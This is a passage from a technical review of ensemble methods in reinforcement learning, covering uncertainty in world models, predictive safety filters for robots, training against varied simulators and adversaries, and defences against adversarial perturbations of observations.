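The shove could not affect disagreement at the step it happened, because the predictors had not yet received a frame that showed it. Two steps later they had received one, and disagreement fell to 74% of its normal level. An alarm set to go off in 5% of unchanged runs went off in only 2% of runs on the slippery floor.

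Differences in how much the block moved do not explain the fall in disagreement. Disagreement normally rises when the block moves more, and the block moved nearly twice as far per step on the slippery floor. When Khan and Šiljak compared only steps with similar movement, the fall was larger.

They attribute this to the predictors ignoring how the block moves between frames, which is where a change in friction would show up. They tested this in two ways. First, a small classifier distinguished slippery-floor frames from normal ones with a score of 0.77 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), so the features contain evidence of the change. Second, they removed all motion by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one. On the slippery floor, this lowered the error of DINO-WM's original predictor by 2.5% and raised the errors of the three new ones by less than 3%. Using frames from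 a different run instead raised the error by 6% to 65%. The predictors therefore use the content of earlier frames but almost none of the motion between them.

Using it could barely have improved their predictions during training. Friction was constant in the training data, and the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current frame and the action almost determined the next frame.

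For the same reason, Khan and Šiljak don't expect more diverse members to help. If no member's prediction depends on the block's motion, a change in that motion can't make the members disagree. Different starting weights alter how members extrapolate from the information they use, but don't make them use more information. Training on varied friction would probably fix this case, but the same problem would remain for anything else that stayed constant in training. Khan and Šiljak propose predictors that infer the current physics from recent motion.

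The argument is convincing for members that differ only in their starting weights and data, but less convincing for randomized prior functions, which Khan and Šiljak say still need to be tested. Each member's fixed random network takes in the whole input, so its output varies with the block's motion, and training cancels that variation only for the kinds of motion in the data. Such members might therefore disagree about a sliding block, though nobody has yet shown that they do.

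The experiment also covers only one task and one type of model, and its three ensemble members received about 5% of the original predictor's training steps. More members or longer training would change the level of disagreement and how often alarms go off. The direction of the result seems more reliable, because every pair of members gave the same pattern, MOReL's measure of disagreement ranked runs almost identically, and the original predictor also ignored motion. The probe's own error was more than half the typical error it measured in normal runs, but correcting for it raised the slippery-floor figure from 2.79 to 3.04.

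### Where disagreement tracks error

Under unchanged physics, disagreement in Khan and Šiljak's ensemble was a useful guide to physical error one step ahead, with a rank correlation of 0.56 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship). In imagined runs without new observations, the correlation fell to 0.22 by step 15. Disagreement kept growing for 50 steps, so the drift that Berger and colleagues found did not occur here, but disagreement no longer separated good predictions from bad ones.

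Khan and Šiljak also found that when they pooled predictions from all steps, the step count ranked errors as well as disagreement did, because error and disagreement both grow with time. Disagreement and error also rose together over time in the robot model of Li and colleagues, but that alone does not show that disagreement can identify the worse of two runs of equal length.

| World model | One step ahead, near the data | Long imagined runs |
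|---|---|---|
| Physical state of the robot | Tracks error well | Rises with error, and supports useful penalties and cut-offs |
| Dreamer-style latent state | Reveals an unfamiliar starting state | Low after the first steps while error grows over 50 steps |
| Features from a frozen encoder | Ranks error moderately well | Ranks error poorly by step 15 |

How well an ensemble's disagreement tracks its error depends as much on closeness to the training data as on the prediction horizon. Khan and Šiljak report that Vakalis, in another test with a frozen encoder, found a rank correlation of 0.68 between the disagreement of five predictors and their error in predicting features when a trained policy chose the actions. With random actions, the correlation was 0.03, which could not be distinguished from zero.

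The good results for physical-state models come from environments whose physics stayed the same. If such a model receives only the current state and action, a slippery floor can't directly affect its disagreement, because each of the five ensemble members makes the same prediction for a given state and action on ice as on asphalt. Disagreement can rise only later, if the robot slides into unfamiliar states. A model that also receives recent history, like the one on ANYmal D, could in principle detect the ice sooner, provided that using this history improved its predictions during training. The gap between the last prediction and the next observation did respond to the slippery floor, but it can be measured only after the robot has acted.

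## Ensembles inside safety filters and constraints

A learned model can also be used in a safety filter, which checks each action the policy proposes before the robot takes it. The filter predicts what would follow from the action and replaces it if the prediction breaks a set limit, such as a maximum tilt or a minimum distance to a wall. Because the limits are explicit, researchers can count how often an agent breaks them, which measures safety more directly than average return does.

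### How a safety filter works

A predictive safety filter solves a planning problem at every step:

1. Take the action that the policy proposes.
2. Search for a sequence of N actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one.
3. Accept a sequence only if every predicted state stays within the limits and the last one lies in the terminal set, a region where a known backup controller can keep the system safe indefinitely.
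4. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe the new state and start again.

Checking only the next state would not be enough. Suppose a delivery robot moves towards a canal at 3 m/s and its brakes slow it by 2 m/s every second, so it needs 2.25 m to stop. One metre from the edge, it is still on dry land, but no action can keep it out of the canal.

The ensemble provides the filter's margin for prediction error. Suppose the edge is 4 m away and five members predict that the robot can stop within 2.1, 2.2, 2.2, 2.3 and 3.8 m, each plus or minus 0.3 m. The mean is about 2.5 m, so a filter that used the mean would let the robot keep its speed. A filter that requires every member's prediction to stay clear of the edge has to slow the robot down earlier, because the last prediction could reach 4.1 m. Such a filter acts on the most pessimistic prediction, just as taking the minimum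 of several critics uses the lowest value estimate.

### Slowing down when unsure

An early use of ensembles for safety had no filter. Kahn, Villaflor and colleagues (2017), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Collision Avoidance*, wanted a robot to learn about obstacles by bumping into them gently. Their networks received a camera image and a planned sequence of movements, and each produced a score f, which the logistic function L(f) = 1/(1 + e^−f) turns into a probability of collision. The planner used a cautious version of that probability,

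L(mean of f + λ × standard deviation of f),

and multiplied it by the square of the robot's speed to get a collision penalty. Suppose the mean score is −3 both in a familiar corridor and in a strange room, but the standard deviation is 0.5 in the corridor and 2 in the room. With λ = 0, the estimated chance of a collision is 5% in both places. With λ = 2, it is 12% in the corridor and 73% in the room. Halving the speed cuts the penalty to a quarter, so the robot slows down in the room.

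In simulation, a quadrotor that ignored uncertainty got close to its target speed of 0.5 m/s but crashed at high speed during training. Including uncertainty in the penalty made the crashes slower, although too large a λ also reduced final performance. To test whether any extra caution would have worked as well, Kahn and colleagues replaced the standard deviation with a constant. Constants of 0.1, 1 and 10 made training no safer, and a constant of 100 made it safer only by slowing the robot far too much. The ensemble's uncertainty therefore gave the planner information about the surroundings.

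The hardware results were more modest. A real quadrotor crashed less, especially at high speeds, but took longer to approach its target speed. A small radio-controlled car had 13% fewer crashes above 0.6 m/s, but this result came from only two training runs per setting.

### Tubes around the planned path

Gronauer, Haider and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification*, put an ensemble inside a predictive safety filter. Their method, X-MPSC, starts from 8,000 steps of data recorded by a simple controller that performs the task badly but keeps the system stable. At 50 steps per second, that is less than three minutes of experience, and it contains no failures. Five probabilistic networks train on this data, and the filter then plans with all of them:

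1. Every member starts from the current state, with no uncertainty.
2. The member predicts the next state and surrounds it with an ellipsoid whose size reflects the noise it predicts.
3. The filter carries this ellipsoid forward to the following step, where the dynamics stretch or shrink it, and adds that step's noise.
4. After N steps, the chain of ellipsoids forms the member's tube, which should contain the real trajectory.
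5. The filter looks for one sequence of actions that keeps all five tubes within the limits and ends all five in the terminal set.

In one dimension, the tube's half-width follows a simple rule:

next half-width = F × current half-width + noise,

where F is the factor by which a deviation from the plan grows in one step. With noise of 0.1 per step, the half-width after ten steps is 2.6 if F = 1.2, but only 0.45 if F = 0.8. X-MPSC therefore plans with feedback: if the robot drifts off the planned path, a correction proportional to the drift pushes it back, which is meant to keep F small.

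If no action sequence satisfies all five ensemble members, the robot follows the rest of its previous plan. The terminal set initially covers only the starting states, then expands to the region spanned by states where the filter found a plan. The expansion is delayed by several rounds of training so that the agent can't immediately exploit a new model's errors.

Gronauer and colleagues tested X-MPSC on a pendulum, a pole balanced on a cart, a two-jointed arm and a drone, with five training runs each. It broke the limits far less often than five safe-learning algorithms that had no such filter, except on the drone, where one of them did about as well. Two of the five had received examples of violations in advance. In a separate test on the pendulum, larger ensembles (up to five members) led to fewer violations.

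Adding a rough physical model, with parameters 20% off, to each network cut violations by about another factor of ten, to zero on the pendulum and almost zero on the drone. This suggests that the networks' own predictions were a weak point. Slow planning is part of the problem, because it limited the networks to at most 20 neurons per hidden layer.

### Treating uncertainty as failure

X-MPSC does not explicitly stop a plan from entering regions where the members have no data. Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics*, argue that this makes its tubes heuristic, and they report frequent failures of such filters. Their own filter, UPSi, adds a constraint: the plan must stay where the ratio

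noise variance / (noise variance + disagreement)

is above a threshold. In the earlier stopping example, the ratio is 1 on the familiar wet leaves and about 0.02 at the untried high speed, so a plan could include the leaves but not the high speed. In tests on standard benchmarks, a simplified version of UPSi was substantially safer during training than earlier filters based on neural networks, and it performed about as well as a standard model-based algorithm.

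Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, learn the filter itself by reinforcement learning. Their algorithm, Dyna-SAuR, repeats four steps:

1. Train an ensemble of seven probabilistic networks on all the data so far.
2. Train a filter entirely inside this model. The filter earns 1 point for every step that is both safe and certain. If the agent breaks a limit or enters a region where the ensemble is too uncertain, the filter loses 100 points and the run ends.
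3. Train the control policy behind the filter, using both the model and 40,000 steps in the real environment.
4. Add the new data, which usually enlarges the certain region, and train a less restrictive filter.

In each state, the filter draws a straight boundary between allowed and disallowed actions and moves any disallowed action to the nearest allowed one. For a cart balancing a pole with a motor force between −1 and 1, it might allow only forces above 0.5 when the pole is tipping over, and almost any force when the pole is upright. A small penalty on restrictiveness stops the filter from blocking more actions than it needs to.

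The filter's value function also gives a lower bound on the expected number of steps before a failure. If Q is its expected score and γ = 0.99, the bound is log((1 − 0.01Q)/2) / log(0.99). A score of 0 corresponds to at least 69 steps and a score of 90 to at least 298. The bound holds for exact values inside the model, but in practice a network estimates them.

Eisele and colleagues tested Dyna-SAuR on two simulated tasks, with ten training runs each. In the first, a cart balancing a pole had to move almost to the end of its track without dropping the pole or leaving the track. In the second, a two-legged walker had to keep its torso within a range of heights and angles. It had to plan its jumps because it could not stop itself from going too high once it was in the air. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per run on the cart task, and on both tasks it had at least 100 times fewer failures than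 each of three other methods. Among the safe methods, its return was the highest on the cart task and about equal to the highest on the walker task, but a model-based algorithm with no safety mechanism had higher returns on both.

These failure counts exclude the initial data collection, which took 30,000 steps for the cart and 4 million for the walker. A partly trained walking agent, with random actions mixed in, collected the walker's data without any safety constraint. For a real robot, most of the danger could occur in that phase. The competing methods had the same number of initial steps before the count began, so the comparison is fair in that respect.

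The same idea works with cameras. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, found that a latent world model could imagine a car driving into an obstacle and then jumping to a safe place. Their filter, UNISafe, therefore measures the ensemble's disagreement about each transition, rather than how familiar the predicted state looks, and treats high disagreement as a failure. They tested it on a simulated robot arm that pulls the middle block from a stack of three:

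| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Known failures and disagreement (UNISafe) | 72% | 20% | 8% |
| Known failures and a cruder uncertainty measure | 54% | 18% | 28% |

The cruder measure does not separate disagreement from noise as well as UNISafe does. It prevented slightly more failures, but more than a quarter of the time it also stopped the robot from finishing.

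### Barriers that loosen and tighten

Strict limits can stop an agent from doing its job at all, which is a serious problem at a busy road junction. A control barrier function turns a limit into a number h that is positive while the state is safe. For two cars, h can be the squared distance between them minus the square of the required distance. The filter then demands

h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now),

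so the margin can shrink by at most a fraction λ per step and never drops below zero.

Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework*, make the barrier depend on an ensemble. Their framework, RUDC, has five critics that each predict a range of possible returns. It computes an uncertainty σ from how much the critics disagree about the worst quarter of outcomes and how widely the outcomes vary within that quarter. The barrier then becomes, leaving out a learned correction for errors in the car's motion model,

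h(next) ≥ (1 − λ) × h(now) − δ(σ).

The slack δ is positive when σ is below its 95th percentile, so RUDC loosens the standard barrier in most situations. In the most uncertain situations, where σ is above that percentile, δ is negative and RUDC tightens the barrier. Beyond the 97.5th percentile, the barrier tightens twice as fast.

Li and colleagues trained the system at a simulated junction without traffic lights and tested it on left turns through traffic denser than in standard tests:

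| Version | Reached the destination | Froze | Collision or other violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 81.6% | 1.9% | 16.5% |
| RUDC without a barrier | 83.3% | 1.2% | 15.5% |
| Fixed barrier | 8.5% | 88.1% | 3.4% |
| RUDC | 86.3% | 5.8% | 7.9% |

The fixed barrier had the fewest violations because the car hardly moved. RUDC had half as many violations as the version without a barrier and still completed most turns.

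It's less clear that the ensemble caused the improvement. The researchers chose the fixed barriers' settings to minimise violations, which favours barriers that freeze the car. Loosening a barrier by a constant amount might have achieved much of the same improvement, but they did not test this, the kind of control that Kahn and colleagues ran. All five critics also train towards their average, which removes disagreement that would otherwise carry back from later states.

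### What the guarantees rest on

The safety argument for X-MPSC is by induction. At the start, the backup controller can keep the system safe. If the filter had a valid plan at the last step, it can still follow the rest of that plan, even if it can't find a new one. That plan ends in the terminal set, where the backup controller can take over, so a system that was safe at the last step can remain safe at this one.

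The induction is sound if the real trajectory stays inside the tubes or between them. A state between two tubes is also safe because the permitted region is convex, so it contains every point between any two of its points. Gronauer and colleagues call the assumption about the trajectory very strong, since a model is only accurate where it has data. The terminal set must also be safe in reality, but X-MPSC estimates it from states where the same model found a plan. A wrong model can therefore make both the tubes and the terminal set wrong.

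The filter's search for a valid plan can also fail. It failed in up to 2% of steps on most tasks, and in about 39% in the worst case on the two-jointed arm. After N failures in a row, X-MPSC replaces the hard limits with penalties, and the guarantee no longer holds even if the model is right.

Other filters have a similar gap between the proof and the learned model:

| Method | What the mathematics establishes | What it assumes about the ensemble |
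|---|---|---|
| X-MPSC | A safe plan remains available at every step | The real trajectory lies within or between the tubes |
| UPSi | The tube contains every state the system can reach | In the certain region, predictions are unbiased and don't understate the noise |
| Dyna-SAuR | A lower bound on the time to failure inside the model | The model is accurate wherever the ensemble is certain |
| UNISafe | A limit on false alarms in familiar situations | New runs resemble the calibration data |

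UPSi's assumption of unbiased predictions rules out shared error by definition. Seo and colleagues set UNISafe's threshold on held-out familiar data so that few familiar transitions exceed it, but this does not limit how many dangerous unfamiliar transitions fall below it. They state that their filter does not guarantee zero failures.

The safety guarantee in *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) also depends on the filter's accuracy. Goodall and Belardinelli prove that, in environments small enough to describe with tables, replacing risky actions keeps the total risk below a chosen level if the filter correctly judges when its backup policy can keep the agent safe. For their deep learning version, they claim safety only "under correct model calibration".

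RUDC weakens the barrier condition itself by adding slack. With λ = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the standard barrier lets h fall by 0.03. With a slack of 0.5, h can fall by 0.53, to −0.23, which means the cars are closer than the required distance. They have not necessarily collided, because that distance includes a buffer, but the barrier no longer guarantees that they keep it.

Some evidence supports the assumptions when the physics is unchanged. Eisele and colleagues compared five of Dyna-SAuR's successive models with the real simulator on a grid of cart and pole states. Every prediction in the certain region had an error below 0.01, and the models were accurate over a considerably larger region. The comparison covered only single-step predictions from one training run on the simpler task.

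A change in the physics can defeat all of these margins at once. Suppose the path to the canal is icy, so the robot needs 9 m to stop instead of 2.25 m. Members trained on dry paths still closely agree on a prediction of about 2.2 m. With the edge 4 m away, every tube ends well short of the water and the certainty constraint is satisfied, so the filter lets the robot keep its speed. Even if the robot braked immediately, it would end up in the canal. The fallback plan would also fail, because it relies on the same brakes. The tests of X-MPSC and Dyna-SAuR did not change the physics between training and use, and Seo and colleagues explicitly assume that no unknown disturbance occurs.

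### The cost in exploration and reward

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) shows that a sufficiently permissive safety filter does not reduce the best achievable performance. In its experiments, a filter with strict guarantees allowed no violations in two tasks across five training runs.

Ensemble filters often block actions that are safe but unfamiliar. X-MPSC earned slightly less reward than the strongest competing method on the cart and the drone, and clearly less on the pendulum and the arm. Adding ensemble members makes it even more cautious, because one member's wrong prediction can block a good action. UNISafe changed about 38% of the actions in the block task.

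The filter also affects what the agent can learn next, because an agent that may act only where the ensemble is certain gathers data mostly inside that region or at its edge. On the cart task, Dyna-SAuR's certain region grew until the cart could reach a goal far outside the initial data. On the walker, performance started strong but stalled, and Eisele and colleagues list slow expansion in high-dimensional tasks as a limitation. The 4 million initial steps reflect the same difficulty, because the filter needs data on the effects of a wide range of six-dimensional actions before it can allow any of them.

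Expanding the terminal set faster is risky. On the cart and pole, X-MPSC's set soon grew to include states from which the controller could not yet recover. A longer delay before each expansion reduced violations on the pendulum, but it also reduced the reward.

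## Altered dynamics and adversarial attacks

An ensemble-based safety filter fails on ice if all its members learned to brake only on dry ground. One remedy is to vary the physics during training so that the agent practises on many surfaces before deployment. Adversarial attacks are harder to prepare for because an attacker can search for conditions that training left out. Researchers have tried ensembles against both problems. The members may be copies of the agent, or they may be simulators, adversaries or input filters around a single policy.

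### An ensemble of simulators

Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues (2016), in *EPOpt*, train one policy on many versions of a simulator. The designer chooses a range for each uncertain property, such as the robot's mass or the friction of the floor. Each round of training then has three steps:

1. Draw 240 sets of properties from these ranges and run the policy once with each.
2. Rank the runs by return and keep the worst fraction ε. With ε = 0.1, this leaves 24 runs.
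3. Update the policy on those runs alone, using TRPO.

The policy receives no information about which version it is in, so it has to find one way of moving that works in all of them. Its objective is to maximise

the average of η(p) over the worst fraction ε of simulators,

where η(p) is the policy's expected return in a simulator with properties p. The technical name for this average is the conditional value at risk. With ε = 1 it is the ordinary mean, and as ε approaches 0 it approaches the single worst case.

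Suppose a delivery robot trains on ten equally likely floors. Policy A earns 100 on nine of them and 0 on the icy one, while policy B earns 80 on all ten. A has the higher mean, 90 to 80. With ε = 0.1, only the worst floor counts, and B scores higher, 80 to 0. They tie at ε = 0.5.

Rajeswaran and colleagues tested this on Hopper, varying its torso mass, the ground friction and two properties of its joints. The table shows returns over a grid of test conditions:

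| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | 25th percentile | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator with average properties | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 646 | 1,323 |
| Ensemble, ε = 1 | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 1,928 | 3,461 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.1 | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,223 | 3,286 |
| Ensemble, ε = 0.05 | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,841 | 2,939 |

A return above 2,500 roughly means that Hopper kept moving for the whole run without falling. By that standard, the policy trained on a single simulator failed in more than half of the tests, and the policy with ε = 1 failed in more than a quarter. With ε = 0.1, the failure rate was between 5% and 10%, but mean return dropped by 5%. Lowering ε to 0.05 barely improved the worst cases and made the rest worse, perhaps because each update then used only 12 runs.

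Using a small ε from the start also made learning unstable. Updates on poor runs mostly teach the policy what to avoid, so it explores too little to discover good behaviour. Rajeswaran and colleagues therefore trained with ε = 1 for the first 100 rounds.

The policy still worked under some changes that the designer had not included. When every simulator had the same torso mass and only the other three properties varied, the policy worked over a broad range of masses, though not as broad as when mass varied too. If the real conditions lie far from the chosen ranges, the agent can adjust the ranges. It runs the policy on the target system, calculates how probable the observed movements are under each candidate set of properties, and gives more weight to the candidates that fit. In one test, Hopper stayed upright after five such runs and performed well after 11, while TRPO would have needed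 more than 20,000 runs from scratch. The target was another version of the same simulator, so some set of properties matched it exactly, which is not guaranteed for a real robot.

### Populations of adversaries

A designer can train a second network to produce difficult conditions instead of listing them. This adversary adds forces to the robot's motor commands and receives the negative of the robot's reward. Vinitsky, Du and colleagues (2020) argue in *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* that training against one adversary can leave the agent no more robust than before.

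In one example, a robot walks east while an adversary controls wind from the north or south. If the wind in a given place always comes from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may fall over when the wind stops or turns. Adding random noise to the adversary's output does not help much, because gusts that change direction at every step cancel out. A single adversary of the usual kind cannot represent a strong, steady wind that might come from either side.

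Adding a second adversary can change which policy is best. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 10 for leaning into the wind, -10 for leaning the wrong way, and 6 for walking with a wide stance in any wind. If the only adversary produces a north wind, the robot does best to lean north. If a second adversary produces a south wind, and the robot is equally likely to face either and cannot tell in advance which, leaning averages 0 and the wide stance is better.

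With n adversaries, the objective is

max over the agent, min over each adversary, of the average over i of the return under actions a + α bᵢ,

where a is the agent's action, bᵢ is the action of adversary i, and α sets the adversary's strength. For each run, the algorithm draws one adversary at random. The agent learns from every run, and each adversary learns only from its own. Nothing in the objective rewards the adversaries for being different. They start from different random weights, and if the agent adapts to one of them, another can profit by pushing the opposite way.

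Vinitsky and colleagues first checked for overfitting by pairing agents with adversaries from other training runs. Agents trained against one adversary did well against it but very badly against those from other runs, while agents trained against three were generally robust to the change.

They then changed the physics. The tasks were Hopper, HalfCheetah and Ant, with ten training runs per method. Each robot faced eight held-out tests in which some parts of its body had unusually high friction and others unusually low. The comparison method was domain randomization, which draws simulators from a designer's ranges and maximises the average return, much like EPOpt with ε = 1. The table shows average returns on the held-out tests:

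| Robot | No adversary | One | Three | Five | Domain randomization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 472 | 913 | 1,598 | 1,565 | 1,636 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,592 | 5,664 | 6,046 | 6,406 | 3,656 |
| Ant | 2,908 | 3,206 | 3,272 | 3,203 | 3,613 |

The evidence that a population of adversaries helps is strong on Hopper and moderate on HalfCheetah. On Ant, three adversaries beat one by 2%, which is too little to count as evidence, and five did no better than one. On Hopper, returns rose with up to three adversaries and then tended to decline as more were added. Vinitsky and colleagues suspect that each adversary learns too little when more of them share a fixed amount of experience, but they did not establish this.

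Domain randomization performed best on two of the three robots. It had an advantage because the researchers tuned the other methods on the same mass and friction ranges it trained on. On HalfCheetah, it did 35% worse than training with no disturbance, because the policy had specialised in very low friction at the expense of the rest of the range. When the researchers moved the friction range from 0.1–0.9 to 0.5–1.5, domain randomization became the most robust method. An average over simulators can hide poor results in many of them. EPOpt's use of the worst fraction addresses this problem. Vinitsky and colleagues suggest combining the two ideas by training only against the strongest adversaries.

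The adversaries can only add limited forces to the motor commands, and these forces cannot reproduce every change in mass or friction. The tests also took place entirely in simulation. *REAL Reinforcement Learning* (Foffano, 2022) extends the adversarial approach to learned world models, using an adversary that picks the worst of three models at each step.

### A penalty on disagreement during training

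An ensemble of Q-functions can make both the agent and its adversary more effective in training. In *Risk Averse Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Seita and colleagues, 2019), each of them has a Q-network with ten heads on shared layers. They choose actions by different scores:

- agent: mean of Q − λ × variance of Q
- adversary: mean of Q + λ × variance of Q

The two Q-functions are trained on opposite rewards, since the adversary earns the negative of what the agent earns. The agent scores each action by its mean value minus λ times its variance. With λ = 0.1, an action with a mean of 3.2 and a variance of 5 scores 2.7, so the agent prefers an action with a mean of 3.0 and a variance of 1, which scores 2.9. The adversary seeks out actions whose value estimates differ across its heads, which should lead the car into situations that neither the agent nor the adversary has learned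 much about.

Pan and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator. The agent first learned to drive undisturbed for 550,000 steps, because an adversary present from the start stopped it from earning anything. After that, the adversary took the controls for one step after every ten. Damage to the car or getting stuck cost 2.5 points. The table shows the average penalty per episode from such events, using each method's best results:

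| Training | No interference | Random interference | Trained adversary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | −0.80 | −3.0 | −4.0 |
| Ensemble | −0.90 | −1.1 | −2.5 |
| Ensemble, random interference | −0.10 | −1.0 | −2.1 |
| Ensemble, random interference, variance term | −0.09 | −0.4 | −2.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary | −0.30 | −0.5 | −1.0 |
| Ensemble, adversary, variance terms | −0.08 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

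The ensemble alone helped considerably under interference but gave no benefit without it. Against a trained adversary, adding the variance term made almost no difference to agents that had practised only with random interference, but it cut the penalty tenfold for agents that had practised with an adversary. In the latter case, the adversary gained a variance term too, so the improvement may come as much from harder practice as from a more cautious agent. After training, the agent acts on the mean of its heads, so the variance term has no direct effect on its driving in these tests.

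The variance measures disagreement among the heads, although Pan and colleagues call it a measure of risk. It therefore adds no penalty for a danger that all the heads estimate correctly. Their evidence comes from one racetrack, and swap tests by Vinitsky and colleagues suggest that success against one trained adversary may not extend to another.

### Why attacks carry over between networks

An attacker can also tamper with the robot's observations by adding a change to the camera image that is too small for a person to notice. Networks are vulnerable because an image has so many pixels. Suppose the gap between two actions' values is a weighted sum of 10,000 pixel brightnesses, each with a weight of 0.01 or −0.01. Shifting every pixel by 0.01 in a random direction typically changes the gap by about 0.01, since most of the shifts cancel out. Shifting each pixel by the same amount in its harmful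 direction changes the gap by 1, a hundred times as much. An agent that tolerates random noise can therefore still be easy to attack.

Ensembles are appealing as a defence because the direction of a harmful change depends on the network's weights. If the members' weights are unrelated, a change tuned to one member acts like random noise on the others, and they outvote that member.

Evidence suggests that an attack on one member of a value ensemble would often affect the others too. In *Vulnerability of Deep Reinforcement Learning to Policy Induction Attacks*, Behzadan and Munir (2017) altered Pong images so that a DQN agent chose a different action. More than 70% of these changes also affected a second Q-network with a similar design, trained on the same stored experience. This was a small test on one game, and it counted altered actions rather than lost points. However, like the members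 of a typical value ensemble, the two networks had similar designs and the same training data but different random weights.

A carry-over rate of 70% is high enough that an attack will usually defeat a majority vote. Suppose an attack on a five-member ensemble always fools the member it targets and fools each of the other four independently with probability 0.7. If all the fooled members choose the same wrong action, that action wins the vote 92% of the time. At a carry-over rate of 10%, it would win only 5% of the time.

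Mixing different algorithms may make attacks harder without preventing them. According to the survey *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), attacks computed for A2C policies must be applied more often against agents trained with other algorithms, but they still markedly reduce those agents' returns.

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, found that some harmful directions are not even specific to a game. Korkmaz computed a direction from a single image and applied it to every image of another episode. The measure of damage runs from 0 for normal play to 1 for choosing the worst action at every step. Across six Atari games:

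- random noise of the same size did damage of 0.03 to 0.08
- a direction from another episode of the same game did damage of 0.52 to 1.0
- a direction from a different game did damage of 0.31 to 0.99.

Training agents to resist attacks did not remove the weakness. Directions computed from ordinary agents still did damage of 0.40, 0.76 and 1.0 to these agents on the same three games. But the results depend on how the direction is computed. With a second method, directions from a different game did almost no damage in three of the six games.

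Korkmaz's explanation is that the environments contain features that help an agent choose actions but can be altered by tiny changes. Any network trained in these environments tends to rely on those features. Korkmaz did not test ensembles, but if the explanation is right, ensemble members trained on the same game will share the weakness, and neither averaging nor voting will remove it.

### Attacks on the whole ensemble

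An attacker who knows all the members of an ensemble can look for a perturbation that harms their average, because the average of five networks is one larger network. The attack does not need to transfer from one member to another.

Averaging still offers some protection, and the earlier formula for correlated errors shows how much. Let each member's sensitivity to the input be an arrow of length 1 that points in its most harmful direction, and let ρ be the average cosine of the angle between two members' arrows. The arrow for the mean of J members then has length

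√(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J).

With five members and ρ = 0, the length is 0.45, so an attacker needs a change about 2.2 times as large for the same effect. This is the best case, and it takes five times the computation of a single network. The factor falls to 1.3 at ρ = 0.5 and 1.04 at ρ = 0.9. These figures are rough because the calculation treats each network as linear near the input.

A recent driving defence averages something other than policies. Mohan, Rößle and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning with an Ensemble Defense Approach*, leave a trained DQN policy unchanged and pass each observation through three filters. The first adds a little random noise. The second is an autoencoder, a network that compresses the observation and reconstructs it as it would normally look. The third keeps only the main patterns of variation found in ordinary driving data.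 The policy then acts on the average of the three outputs. Over 100 simulated episodes of motorway driving, the results were:

| Condition | Mean reward | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 30.63 | 0.03 |
| Attack, no defence | 5.87 | 0.50 |
| Attack, noise filter | 6.57 | 0.25 |
| Attack, autoencoder | 6.94 | 0.24 |
| Attack, main patterns only | 7.15 | 0.26 |
| Attack, average of all three | 18.38 | 0.09 |

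The average did far better than any single filter, which suggests that the filters leave different errors behind. It recovered 60% of the normal reward, but the collision rate was three times normal. In a simpler merging task it recovered nearly all of the reward (11.49, against 11.93 without an attack).

Mohan and colleagues used a simple one-step attack, computed against the policy without accounting for the filters. An attacker who knew about the filters could target them and the policy together. The noise filter, for example, leaves the attacker's change in place, so a third of that change reaches the policy through this filter unless the other two cancel it. Mohan and colleagues plan to test stronger attacks. For agents with world models, the benchmark *ARB4WM* (2026) already includes an "adaptive-defense gap" as a separate result from the performance a defence recovers.

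These experiments therefore provide little evidence of how well a voting ensemble of policies would withstand an attack designed against all its members. The carry-over results and the formula both suggest that voting would offer only modest protection.

### Choosing among policies online

A set of policies can also help without a vote. In the earlier example with a carry-over rate of 70%, a majority of the five members resists the attack only 8% of the time, but at least one member resists it 76% of the time, though it is difficult to find out which one.

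Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, let the agent find out by trial. Their starting point is that a policy trained for the worst attack is often too cautious when the attack is weak or absent. They therefore keep several policies and choose among them with a standard algorithm called EXP3:

1. Give every policy the same weight.
2. At the start of each episode, draw one policy at random according to the weights and run it to the end.
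3. Divide its return by the probability of having drawn it, and add the result to that policy's total.
4. Give each policy a new weight in proportion to e^(η × total), where η sets the speed of learning.

The division compensates for policies that rarely run. A policy that runs in a tenth of episodes and earns 50 points each time is credited with 500 points for each of those episodes, which averages to 50 per episode over all episodes.

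The set should be small, so Liu and colleagues leave out dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some random mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. Suppose there are two attackers and four policies:

| Policy | Return against attacker 1 | Return against attacker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 20 |
| B | 20 | 100 |
| C | 50 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 70 |

Choosing A or B by a coin toss earns 60 against either attacker, so C is dominated. D is not dominated, because it earns more than either A or B when the attacker is chosen at random. Training adds one policy at a time, searching each round for the policy and attacker that give the new policy its largest lead over the best existing one. In the example, it adds A, then B, then D, and then stops.

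Liu and colleagues compared a set of five policies with three robust training methods on simulated robots. The closest competitor under the strongest attack was a method called WocaR-PPO:

| Robot | WocaR-PPO, no attack | WocaR-PPO, strongest attack | Set of five, no attack | Set of five, strongest attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 2,579 | 3,652 | 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 2,722 | 6,319 | 5,803 |
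| HalfCheetah | 6,032 | 4,269 | 7,095 | 4,411 |
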